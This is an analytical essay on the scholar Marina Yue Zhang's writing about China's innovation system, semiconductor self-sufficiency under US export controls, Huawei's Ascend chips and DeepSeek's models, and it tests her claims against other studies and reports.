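# Marina Yue Zhang on China's AI industry, chips and technology policy

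## Zhang's work and explanation of Chinese innovation

Marina Yue Zhang is an innovation scholar and Associate Professor at the University of Technology Sydney's Australia-China Relations Institute (UTS:ACRI), which still listed Zhang among its experts in November 2026. Zhang writes about how Chinese companies develop technology and how the Chinese and US governments try to steer or stop them. In much of this work, Zhang examines whether China's technology comes mainly from state plans or from companies competing for customers. The answer affects how far Washington can hold Chinese industry back by cutting off supplies, and how far Beijing can make up the loss by ordering more research.

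### From IBM to UTS:ACRI

Zhang earned a first degree in biological sciences at Peking University, then an MBA and a PhD at the Australian National University. In an article for the *South China Morning Post*, Zhang (2024) recalls starting out at the American computer company IBM in Greater China, when the firm still worked across the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan without friction. According to the author note for Zhang's latest book on the bookseller AbeBooks' site, Zhang also worked for the telecoms company Ericsson and co-founded two technology start-ups in China. The Australia-China Relations Institute's profile, *Marina Yue Zhang*, lists academic posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at UNSW and Swinburne in Australia before Zhang moved to UTS.

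The IBM article gives a small example of latecomer catch-up, in which firms that enter an industry late close the technical gap with its leaders. IBM advised Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker, on how to organise product development, and Zhang credits that advice with making Huawei significantly more efficient. Actions by both governments later strained the relationship. In 2014 Beijing began a campaign to reduce reliance on IBM and two other American suppliers, Oracle and EMC, above all in government and critical infrastructure. Washington later tightened its export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers. Such controls have the most effect at a chokepoint, a part of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can halt a rival's production by refusing to sell. IBM closed its China Research Lab in 2021 and two more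 Chinese laboratories in 2024.

Most readers meet Zhang through commentary. According to the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank that also publishes Zhang, this work has appeared in outlets including *The National Interest*, *The Diplomat* and *The Conversation*, and Zhang has appeared on BBC News and Bloomberg TV. The Australia-China Relations Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists about thirty commentary pieces that Zhang wrote that year, alone or with others. It also lists 33 journal articles, none by Zhang. Zhang's scholarly output for 2025 was a book chapter on China's semiconductor self-sufficiency and a handful of conference papers on topics such as government venture capital and how neighbouring firms share resources. Zhang also wrote a report on the China-Australia Free Trade Agreement, based on 40 interviews with people in industry. Earlier journal writing includes Zhang's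 (2024) review of *Cold War 2.0*, a book on AI and great-power conflict.

Zhang's opinion articles deserve different treatment from her other writing. They take five to seven minutes to read, seldom present original data and tend to close with advice to governments. Zhang ends the IBM article, for instance, by urging Washington to treat China as a collaborator. The articles offer informed judgements made quickly, and readers must look elsewhere for figures to test them.

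UTS founded the institute in 2014 with a single donation of A$1.8 million, made in December 2013 by Huang Xiangmo, founder and chairman of the Yuhu Group. The university spread the money over three years to 2016. In 2025 the university supplied 95 per cent of the institute's income of about A$1.76 million. The other A$89,000 came from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, China Construction Bank, the builder John Holland, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons and community donations. The New Daily's *The think tanks shaping Australia* (2019) reported that suspicion about donors' agendas had threatened to overshadow the institute's work, even after it made its donors public. The institute responds that outside contributors neither set its direction nor influence its research. It takes no position of its own on any issue, and its authors reach their conclusions independently.

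### What is chaotic and what is ordered

Zhang's fullest account of Chinese innovation is *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine: Chaotic Order* (Oxford University Press, 2022), written with Mark Dodgson, an emeritus professor at the University of Queensland, and David Gann, a professor of innovation and entrepreneurship at Oxford's Saïd Business School. They describe China's innovation system as closer to a natural ecosystem, according to the publisher's synopsis on AbeBooks, and reject the widely held belief that an all-powerful government created and controls it.

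The chaos comes from entrepreneurs at the bottom, who try out new technologies, business models and ways of organising a company, each for private gain and mostly in isolation from the rest. The three authors compare these trials to genetic mutations, which are random at first and mostly lead nowhere. Order emerges afterwards, without anyone having to pick winners in advance. The market selects the trials that fit best, and the "machine" of the title then amplifies them. A company with a product that sells can draw on China's many manufacturers, supply chains and clusters of innovative firms, and can reach a huge, digitally literate population through very large online platforms.

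Government shapes the conditions for this innovation. In a May 2022 article for The Conversation, Zhang, Dodgson and Gann explain that officials write regulations to suit the state's objectives and send signals to investors through public investment and policy settings. Private businesses then pursue opportunities in their own interest. In their book, they say that policy matters most where a market is immature or has failed, and that the system works best where the market prevails. They call Chinese policy pragmatic and adaptive, meaning that officials adjust it as they see how firms respond to it.

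Drug development, one of the industries the three authors discuss in that article, shows how the parts work together. China's rules on biotechnology and biopharmaceuticals are relatively relaxed, and researchers and investors responded by gathering in several clusters, where companies choose their own projects. The size of the country then helps these companies, because in a population of more than 1.4 billion even a rare disease has many patients. Companies can therefore build large patient databases and use them to fit treatments to a person's genes, environment and way of life. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which had developed machine learning for other businesses, have also moved into pharmaceutical research.

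In mobile payments, by contrast, the state intervened after the market had produced its winners. Regulators required the big technology firms, by then powerful, to share user data and to consolidate "platform goods" such as payment services across their ecosystems. The authors present this as a defence of fair competition. The two examples illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. The authors give no figures for either case, and in so short a piece they only assert that light regulation drew the biotechnology investors.

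### How far the state directs

Innovation in China was once largely directed from above. Fu and Qiao (2026), in *Innovation systems and evolutionary economics*, trace the history in three phases. By 1955 the country had 842 research institutes and 425,000 science and technology personnel, working under central planning on the Soviet model. State-organised campaigns delivered the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" weapons and space programme. But research institutes did the research while enterprises concentrated on production, and civilian innovation suffered because there was little incentive to connect the two. After 1978 reformers dismantled much of this system. By 2005 they had turned nearly 60 per cent of the research institutes into enterprises, and large firms had absorbed about another 30 per cent.

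The third phase, which began in 2005, is harder to assign to either side. Private firms became central actors, as Zhang and the co-authors would expect. Yet the phase opened with a state plan for 2006 to 2020, and after 2012 the leadership raised the national aim from catching up to leading. Fu and Qiao regard firms as the main source of innovation in any country but add that the state plays an especially large part in economies that start late. Their view is compatible with the book's thesis but gives government more credit than the ecosystem image suggests.

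Zhang (2023), in the online journal *Pearls and Irritations*, has since described the Chinese state itself as divided, with policy emerging from a struggle among several "institutional logics", the different rules and interests by which parts of the system operate. State competes with market, central authorities negotiate with local ones, interest groups push their own causes, and officials at each level interpret the same policy in their own way, so the result may not be what its drafters intended. Zhang also sees a notable shift towards central control as domestic problems mount, which is hard to square with her picture of a divided state. If Chinese innovation works best where markets prevail, that shift should slow it down. Zhang, Dodgson and Gann had already warned in 2022 that freedom for business might be declining, citing the previous year's crackdown on financial technology and private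 tutoring.

The book's supporters include Lee Howell, a former managing director of the World Economic Forum, and Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Lin praises the book's "solid empirical research" in an endorsement that the bookseller Akademika reproduces. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and these do not address the weak points in the book's argument.

One such point is the comparison with biology. Fu and Qiao, discussing evolutionary economics in general, observe that a company can deliberately change its routines, whereas an organism cannot change its genes. Following the economist Richard Nelson, they also report that an industry's productivity grows far more because firms adopt better routines than because good firms displace bad ones. Zhang's own account of Huawei fits this view, since Huawei improved its product development with help from IBM,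 which already had a better method, rather than finding one by chance and waiting for the market to reward it. Catch-up is mostly purposeful learning, which a government can help or hinder, though random mutation may describe many start-ups guessing at what customers want.

The theory may also explain too much. If the state steps in when markets fail and holds back when they work, any success can count as good pragmatism and any failure as bad policy. The synopsis adds that China's scale and diversity make the system self-correcting and stronger under pressure, which would be hard to disprove over a short period. The claim that tighter political control damages innovation is much easier to test, because it predicts a specific outcome.

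They write that in 2022 China depended on foreign suppliers for certain critical technologies and did too little basic research, the kind that seeks new knowledge without a product in view. In The Conversation they argue that China scores well mostly on measures of quantity. The country published a huge number of scientific papers but lagged far behind the United States in highly cited ones. It applied for more international patents than any other country, but with less scientific influence and commercial value per patent than its competitors. It also trained the most science and engineering graduates while lacking top talent in AI and semiconductors. Catch-up policies target technologies that others have already shown to work. Moving past that stage, they write, requires longer-term research funding and a research culture that tolerates failure.

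### Self-reliance and openness in the state's plans

China's Communist Party has traditionally used the Third Plenum, the third full meeting of its Central Committee after a party congress, to decide on economic reform. Zhang (2024) reviewed the July 2024 plenum in *East Asia Forum* that August and found its communiqué understated compared with those of earlier Third Plenums. At the 1978 plenum, the party had shifted its focus from class struggle to economic development, and at the 2013 plenum, the first under Xi Jinping, it had launched reforms across many sectors. In the 2024 communiqué, the party promised stability and several balancing acts, including pursuing technological self-reliance while opening further to the world.

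Zhang thinks those two aims contradict each other. A country that wants to make everything itself gives foreign firms less reason to invest and its own scientists less reason to work abroad. Zhang thinks self-reliance could well produce stronger Chinese competitors in electric vehicles, semiconductors and green technology, but that it would be hard to sustain and could split the world's technical standards. Zhang's proposed solution is to reform education and science so that Chinese researchers take a larger part in global networks, and to give investors predictable rules and protection for private assets, including intellectual property.

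The article also applies the book's reasoning to the years since 2019. Regulation of private business had given the impression that the state was taking more control and preferred its own enterprises. Zhang argues that young people concluded a secure public-sector job was a better choice than starting a company, and that the resulting decline in innovative private firms would hurt long-run growth. This is how central control would deprive the machine of its "mutations". Zhang offers no data on business formation to support this argument.

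Even so, Zhang was hopeful, calling the communiqué "a pragmatic policy blueprint" that moved away from the left of Chinese politics. Zhang thought it might slow the drift towards protectionism and technological separation. By contrast, in a piece that UTS (2024) published eight days later, Michael Clarke and Jade Guan found little of substance that was new in the same plenum. They thought the resolution restated Xi's existing agenda, in which the state leads the drive for self-sufficiency, keeps firm ideological control and treats development and national security as inseparable.

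Later party documents support Clarke and Guan, at least on priorities. The Central Committee met again in October 2025 to prepare the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Caixin's *How Tech Self-Reliance Shapes China's New Five-Year Plan* (2025) reported that the meeting's communiqué made technological self-reliance central to national strategy. Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025) also concluded that self-reliance was now the priority. Opening up may remain a stated goal, but the balance Zhang saw in 2024 had shifted towards self-reliance.

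Beijing released the plan itself in March 2026. No title among Zhang's 2025 commentary pieces refers to the plan or to the October meeting, and the *East Asia Forum* article predates both. Gruzer (2026) writes in *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* that the plan treats AI and robotics as drivers of growth, sets ambitious targets for AI adoption, and includes a state-backed venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan for those fields and other emerging technologies. A fund of that size could act as the kind of signal Zhang, Dodgson and Gann described in 2022, which private investors follow while companies compete over what to build, or it could let officials choose the companies. The outcome depends on who selects the investments and whether unsuccessful companies are allowed to fail.

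## Can China make its own advanced chips?

China's state investment fund for semiconductors, known in the industry as the "Big Fund", long predates the 2026 plan. Between 2014 and June 2023, it invested $51 billion. That month, Zhang (2023) asked in *The National Interest* how well prepared China was to make its own chips. Zhang's short answer was "not much". Japan had just announced export controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, adding to the American controls of October 2022. Zhang also asked whether such measures would hold China back or push it to catch up.

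### Zhang's estimates in June 2023

Zhang measures readiness by domestic substitution, the Chinese share of what China's chip industry uses. The 2023 estimates are out of date, and Zhang gives no source or method for them, but they show where the industry was weak. Chinese start-ups were working at nearly every stage of production, yet their share was below 5 per cent in most areas.

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. American sanctions had stopped Huawei from updating its EDA software, even though the company held permanent licences. Huawei was reportedly writing a replacement. Zhang thought it was too early to say how well the replacement worked or whether other companies would use it.

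A factory then prints the circuits on a silicon wafer through lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern onto a coating of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Zhang put domestic substitution in lithography, the replacement of foreign products with Chinese ones, below 1 per cent. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) could support mass production only at 90 nanometres or larger. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space.

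Etching machines cut the printed pattern into the wafer. Domestic substitution for these machines had reached about 10 per cent, and one Chinese company, AMEC, made them for advanced chips. Zhang reckoned that a factory using Chinese lithography and etching machines, and exposing each wafer several times, could mass-produce chips at 65 nanometres or somewhat below. Such chips would meet most military needs and go into most cars and household electronics.

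Materials were another worry. Japanese companies held more than 85 per cent of the world photoresist market and more than half the market in 14 of the 19 core chipmaking materials. China made some low-end photoresist but imported almost all of its high-end photoresist. Zhang recalled that Japan had disrupted the whole industry in 2019 by restricting exports of just three materials to South Korea.

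SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, said it could in theory make 14-nanometre chips with its existing DUV machines. Zhang judged that the company was a long way from making them in volume with a high proportion that work.

### How sanctions could help Chinese suppliers

Zhang blames China's slow progress mainly on a lack of customers. Chinese makers of phones and computers had to compete worldwide, so they bought imported chips, which were cheaper, more powerful and more energy-efficient. Chinese chip designers passed over local design software for similar reasons, and Chinese factories passed over local machines and materials. Suppliers without orders had little chance to find and fix faults in their products, so even with subsidies they stayed too far behind to win orders.

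In Zhang's account, US export controls forced Chinese chip buyers and suppliers to work together, because they could no longer count on foreign supplies. The timing also helped, because ten years earlier Chinese firms would have had too little technology to build on. Zhang called this a "window of opportunity" for catching up, without predicting how long that would take. The argument fits a little awkwardly with the view in Zhang's 2022 book that Chinese innovation works best where the market prevails. Chinese buyers had kept choosing foreign chip suppliers until the US government's restrictions gave domestic suppliers a chance.

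Zhang also warned that "self-sufficiency often runs the risk of leading to self-isolation." The world's chip companies spent $71 billion on research and development in 2021, more than the Big Fund had invested since its founding, to meet the demands of customers around the world. A Chinese industry cut off from those companies and customers could spend its money reinventing what others already have, as the Economics Observatory also warns.

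One objection is that Beijing wanted to replace imports anyway. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a Chinese roadmap of September 2015 that set market-share targets for domestic toolmakers. The first major American chip controls came in 2018, so they did not create the ambition. But Zhang's point is about customers, and the timing supports it. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put the Chinese share of China's equipment market at only 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened, because factories did not want the machines despite years of state support, and the share rose afterwards.

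In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo (2026) makes the same case from interviews and industry sources. Triolo argues that without the controls, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior local machines, and expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically, even without government support. But the government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers when they add capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Fear of losing foreign supplies and pressure from Beijing both push chipmakers to buy local equipment, and nobody has separated the two effects.

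### What Chinese factories make and buy now

Zhang underestimated SMIC. Soon afterwards, in September 2023, Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). But Zhang was right about the machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* attributes the chip to foreign DUV equipment that SMIC had acquired despite the controls.

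SMIC still depends on that equipment. Triolo reports that it uses ASML's DUV machines for its 7-nanometre chips and for limited output at 5 nanometres. To print features too fine for the machines to print in one pass, SMIC exposes the same layer up to four times, and yields are often low and uneven. It appears to have enough machines for about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at two Shanghai plants. Triolo thinks that all Chinese factories together could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026. The 5-nanometre output is less certain because, as of early 2026, nobody had taken apart a Chinese product and clearly found a 5-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on a commercial scale.

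Figures for domestic substitution have risen a lot since 2023, but they measure different things. Lee (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, cites a Chinese research firm's estimate that Chinese machines made up 35 per cent of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. By value, they accounted for only about 23 per cent of that year's purchases. Chinese companies have supplied the easier machines first, and most of the money still goes abroad. Shivakumar and colleagues put the domestic share at 40 per cent in etching and in deposition, which lays thin films on the wafer. Zhang gives a figure only for etching, of 10 per cent. Little has changed in photoresist. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist used with immersion machines at under 1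 per cent.

The domestic share is harder to establish for lithography. Tom's Hardware puts it at around 18 per cent, with none in EUV. Yet Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese companies had just 0.2 per cent of the world lithography market in 2025. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales that year. If it bought a similar share of all lithography machines, 0.2 per cent of the world market would be roughly 0.6 per cent of the Chinese one. By that estimate, Zhang's "below 1 per cent" still held two years later. The 18 per cent figure is probably a share of the number of machines, including cheap ones for simple work, rather than of their value.

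The next few years could change this. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines. Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, writes that the company plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but that their precision, output and yield remain unproven. Bank of America calculated that ASML would lose only 2.4 per cent of its revenue even if Aishengna met its 2027 target. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE claimed in November that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its own machines for printing wafers were Chinese. That figure does not show how well the machines print.

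Chinese toolmakers now have the customers that Zhang said they lacked. Naura, which has the broadest product range, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. But the toolmakers are also undercutting one another, and Tom's Hardware found that gross margins were falling at every major company. Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group, found that China still imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, because its chip factories were expanding fast enough to buy more from both Chinese and foreign suppliers.

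### How good is Huawei's Ascend 910C?

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a processor for training and running AI models. In an article published in May 2025, Zhang called it "comparable to top US offerings" (UTS, 2025). The measured results do not support this. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations after a US policy change in December 2025, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100. By May 2025, Nvidia was already selling the H100's better successor, Blackwell. McGuire estimates that the best American chips have about five times the raw processing power of the best Chinese ones.

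Zhang's claim looks stronger for whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the chips, while the Nvidia systems it competes with have 72, so Huawei compensates for weaker chips by using more of them. This works only if Huawei can make enough chips. The lowest estimate for 2025 is 200,000, from the US Commerce Department. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave 300,000 to 400,000, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published that July, mentions projections of 700,000 or more. By comparison, Nvidia expected to make four to five million.

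The higher estimates for Huawei include chips that China did not fully manufacture. Rhodium Group describes how Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms to obtain processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC in Taiwan. McGuire estimates that Huawei obtained nearly three million of these dies over 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Some of the 910Cs that impressed observers in 2025 may therefore be evidence of Taiwan's manufacturing ability rather than China's.

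Memory is the other constraint. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and Washington restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage. Triolo considers CXMT the only mainland company with a well-documented route to making HBM in quantity, and expects it to make mostly older generations in 2026. Park reports that people in the industry doubt China can mass-produce even HBM3 and HBM3E, which are no longer the newest generations, within two to three years.

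### What Washington said about Ascend chips

In the same May 2025 article, Zhang described a "sweeping US ban" on Ascend chips. According to Zhang, the Commerce Department had declared on 13 May that using them anywhere in the world would violate American export rules.

The department's first press statement did say roughly that, but the formal document was more cautious. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), warned that using the chips "risks violating U.S. export controls" and could bring enforcement action. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in breach of the controls, and General Prohibition 10 restricts dealings in such goods. The department then softened the press statement. The Japan Times reported that the new version referred to "the risks of using" Chinese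 chips and dropped the words "anywhere in the world". The law firm Akin Gump dates the updated statement to 16 May, the day UTS posted Zhang's article, so Zhang may have worked from the original.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the distinction matters. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) called the documents "nonregulatory guidance", but Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* told clients that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on both Americans and foreigners. "Ban" therefore overstates the legal text, though a foreign company that relied on American technology had good reason to treat the guidance as one. Zhang did explain that such companies risked losing that technology, even though using the chips broke no law in their own countries.

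### Have the controls worked?

A year later, Zhang's assessment was more measured. In May, before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Zhang (2026) called the results of the controls "mixed". The controls had raised Chinese companies' costs and restricted their access to the best hardware, but had also sped up the search for domestic alternatives. Zhang wrote that China still depended on foreign lithography and remained behind Taiwan and South Korea in the most advanced manufacturing.

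McGuire makes the strongest case that the controls work. SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to move well beyond 7 nanometres, so Huawei has little room to improve its chips. According to Huawei's published plans, the Ascend models due in 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire multiplies performance by volume and finds that Huawei would make only about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, even with production figures for Huawei twice as high as the top public estimates. The conclusion would hold even if the forecast were badly wrong, because a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's.

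Triolo, by contrast, says that the chokepoint strategy has failed. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. McGuire counts the computing power China can produce up to 2027, while Triolo looks at whether Chinese toolmakers are building an industry that could escape American control around the end of the decade. Both may be right, and Zhang's "mixed" allows for that. Rhodium Group's point that the controls leaked is a reason for caution about declaring failure. Huawei got its dies from Taiwan, Chinese companies had stockpiled memory, and foreign engineers were still servicing SMIC's machines, so some early Chinese successes are weak evidence of what tighter controls would do. McGuire's evidence is stronger for the next year or two, because factories and memory plants take years to build.

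### The chips Beijing turned away

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with US limits. It had much less processing power than Nvidia's best chips but plenty of memory, which suited it to running AI models rather than training them. The US government restricted it in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The government reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and software that AI systems run on. Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it.

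In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire warned that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. American regulators cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing blocked the purchases.

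McGuire had thought Beijing was almost certainly bargaining when it refused the H20, but its refusal of a far better chip makes that harder to believe. Brookings thinks Chinese officials no longer trust American suppliers and accept weaker AI models for now in order to have a strong chip industry later. This is Zhang's mechanism with the roles reversed, since Washington had eased its restrictions a little and Beijing kept the chips out so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers. It is also the self-isolation that Zhang warned of, and it hurts China's AI developers.

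Those developers could also get American computing power by renting Nvidia chips over the internet, which US rules allowed. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly did so from data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had announced that it would require a licence to export American chips for entities headquartered in China, even when the facilities are in another country. Brookings saw this as an attempt to stop such rentals. It considered the reported renting too small to show that China depends on American chips, though it thought Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would gladly use more of them.

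## DeepSeek, Manus and the Chinese state

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, drew worldwide attention by performing well with second-best American chips. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Its app soon topped the American app stores, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day. On 29 January, Zhang and Wanning Sun, a media scholar who is deputy director of UTS:ACRI, asked in The Conversation what this meant for competition between China and the United States (Sun and Zhang 2025).

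They write that R1's success is a lesson to Beijing that excessive control kills innovation. DeepSeek got round American restrictions by stockpiling downgraded Nvidia chips before Washington banned them. Releasing its models openly lets the company draw on outside expertise and make up for scarce resources. Its researchers trained in China, which undermines both the idea that Chinese firms only imitate and the case for keeping Chinese graduate students out of American universities. Their main doubt is whether a Chinese AI tool can compete globally under censorship, since DeepSeek's chatbot would not say what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989.

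The evidence supports the claim about chips. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a weaker version of the H100. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), also concludes that the controls had little early effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. Sun and Zhang's word "evade" is too strong for purchases made before a ban. Stockpiles also run down, and by July 2025 a shortage of high-end chips may already have been delaying R1's planned successor.

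### What the $5.6 million paid for

Sun and Zhang repeat reports that R1 cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4o. The best-known figure, $5.576 million, is for V3, the general-purpose model of December 2024 on which DeepSeek built R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, although it trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000.

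The sum covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports expert estimates that put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. The two runs together therefore cost less than $6 million, but that total doesn't measure what a competitor would need to spend to reach the same point.

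The figure for the run itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had found ways to use less of the model at a time, but the known relationship between a model's size and the computation it requires still held.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of the network's many small sub-networks. Computation depends mainly on the parameters in use, so V3 needs very roughly an eighteenth of the computation of a model that used all 671 billion for every token.

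DeepSeek also saved memory by finding a way to compress the running record that a model keeps of the text so far. The record spares the model from reprocessing all of that text before it writes each new token. V2, the May 2024 model that combined both methods, cost 42.5 per cent less to train than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Its record was 93.3 per cent smaller, and it could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast. For V3, DeepSeek added 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual kind but faster, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. It also trained the model to predict several tokens ahead, which improved its results. This engineering did much to ease DeepSeek's shortage of resources, although Sun and Zhang credit openness with easing it.

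### Did none of them study overseas?

Sun and Zhang write that of the graduates and students whom DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, recruited, "none studied overseas". Zegart and Johnston checked the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue that records the institutions researchers name on their publications. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just a year.

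The American number is probably too high. A catalogue of this kind can mix up people who share a name, and this one links DeepSeek's authors to institutions such as Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell manufacturer. It also shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, but Sun and Zhang write that Liang never studied abroad. An affiliation can also be a job rather than a degree. Still, "none" would be correct only if every foreign record were a mistake or a job, which is unlikely.

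Their broader point still holds. In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart extended the study for the Hoover Institution to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Confusing people who share a name would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share may be higher. Closing American universities to Chinese students would not have stopped most of these people. But the authors with American ties were the most cited, so training in the United States may have mattered more than their numbers suggest.

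### The crackdown and what ended it

Sun and Zhang write that a sweeping crackdown on companies such as Alibaba stifled enthusiasm for innovation until mid-2023. Then, they say, ChatGPT shocked China's technology companies, and the government loosened its control. They date ChatGPT to 2023, but OpenAI released it in November 2022.

Singer and Sheehan describe a similar sequence of events but give more causes for it. Starting in 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Officials thought China could withstand the effects. The economy grew 8.4 per cent in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition.

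By the end of 2022 China's economic growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent, people were protesting against Covid lockdowns, Washington had restricted chip sales, and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. Even then, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, first tried to tighten control. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have made AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is impossible. Scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules that July were softer. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), also signed them, which suggests that the government was now giving growth more weight.

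Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If they are right, DeepSeek's success gave Beijing a reason to tighten control, the opposite of the lesson Sun and Zhang drew from it. Authorities in Zhejiang province have reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. A weak economy may still discourage the government from tightening control.

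One company's example is also not enough to show that control stops innovation. Chinese facial-recognition companies led the world during the crackdown, and Sun and Zhang do not discuss them. DeepSeek fits Zhang's older theory of "chaotic order", since it was a private venture that no official had picked as a winner.

Censorship has hurt Chinese models abroad less than feared. Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila. Developers who want help with code may never ask about Tiananmen, and those who download a model can modify it. Trust could matter more for AI agents, which need a user's passwords and permission to act.

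### V4 and Chinese chips

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. In May, Zhang wrote that it might prove more significant than the company's earlier models because it reportedly works closely with chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors. That would tie Chinese models to Chinese hardware and bring China closer to a self-sufficient AI stack.

How much nearer depends on what the chips are used for. Running a finished model for users is the easiest job, and training one from scratch, or pre-training, is the hardest. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from July, describes a job of intermediate difficulty, further training of all the parameters of V4 models on Huawei's Ascend SuperPOD, a system of many linked chips. This is a serious use of Chinese hardware, but pre-training took more than 95 per cent of the GPU hours for V3. In *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025),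 the AI newsletter Interconnects expected leading Chinese models to continue training on Nvidia and other Western chips for the foreseeable future. Zhang offers no evidence that V4 was an exception.

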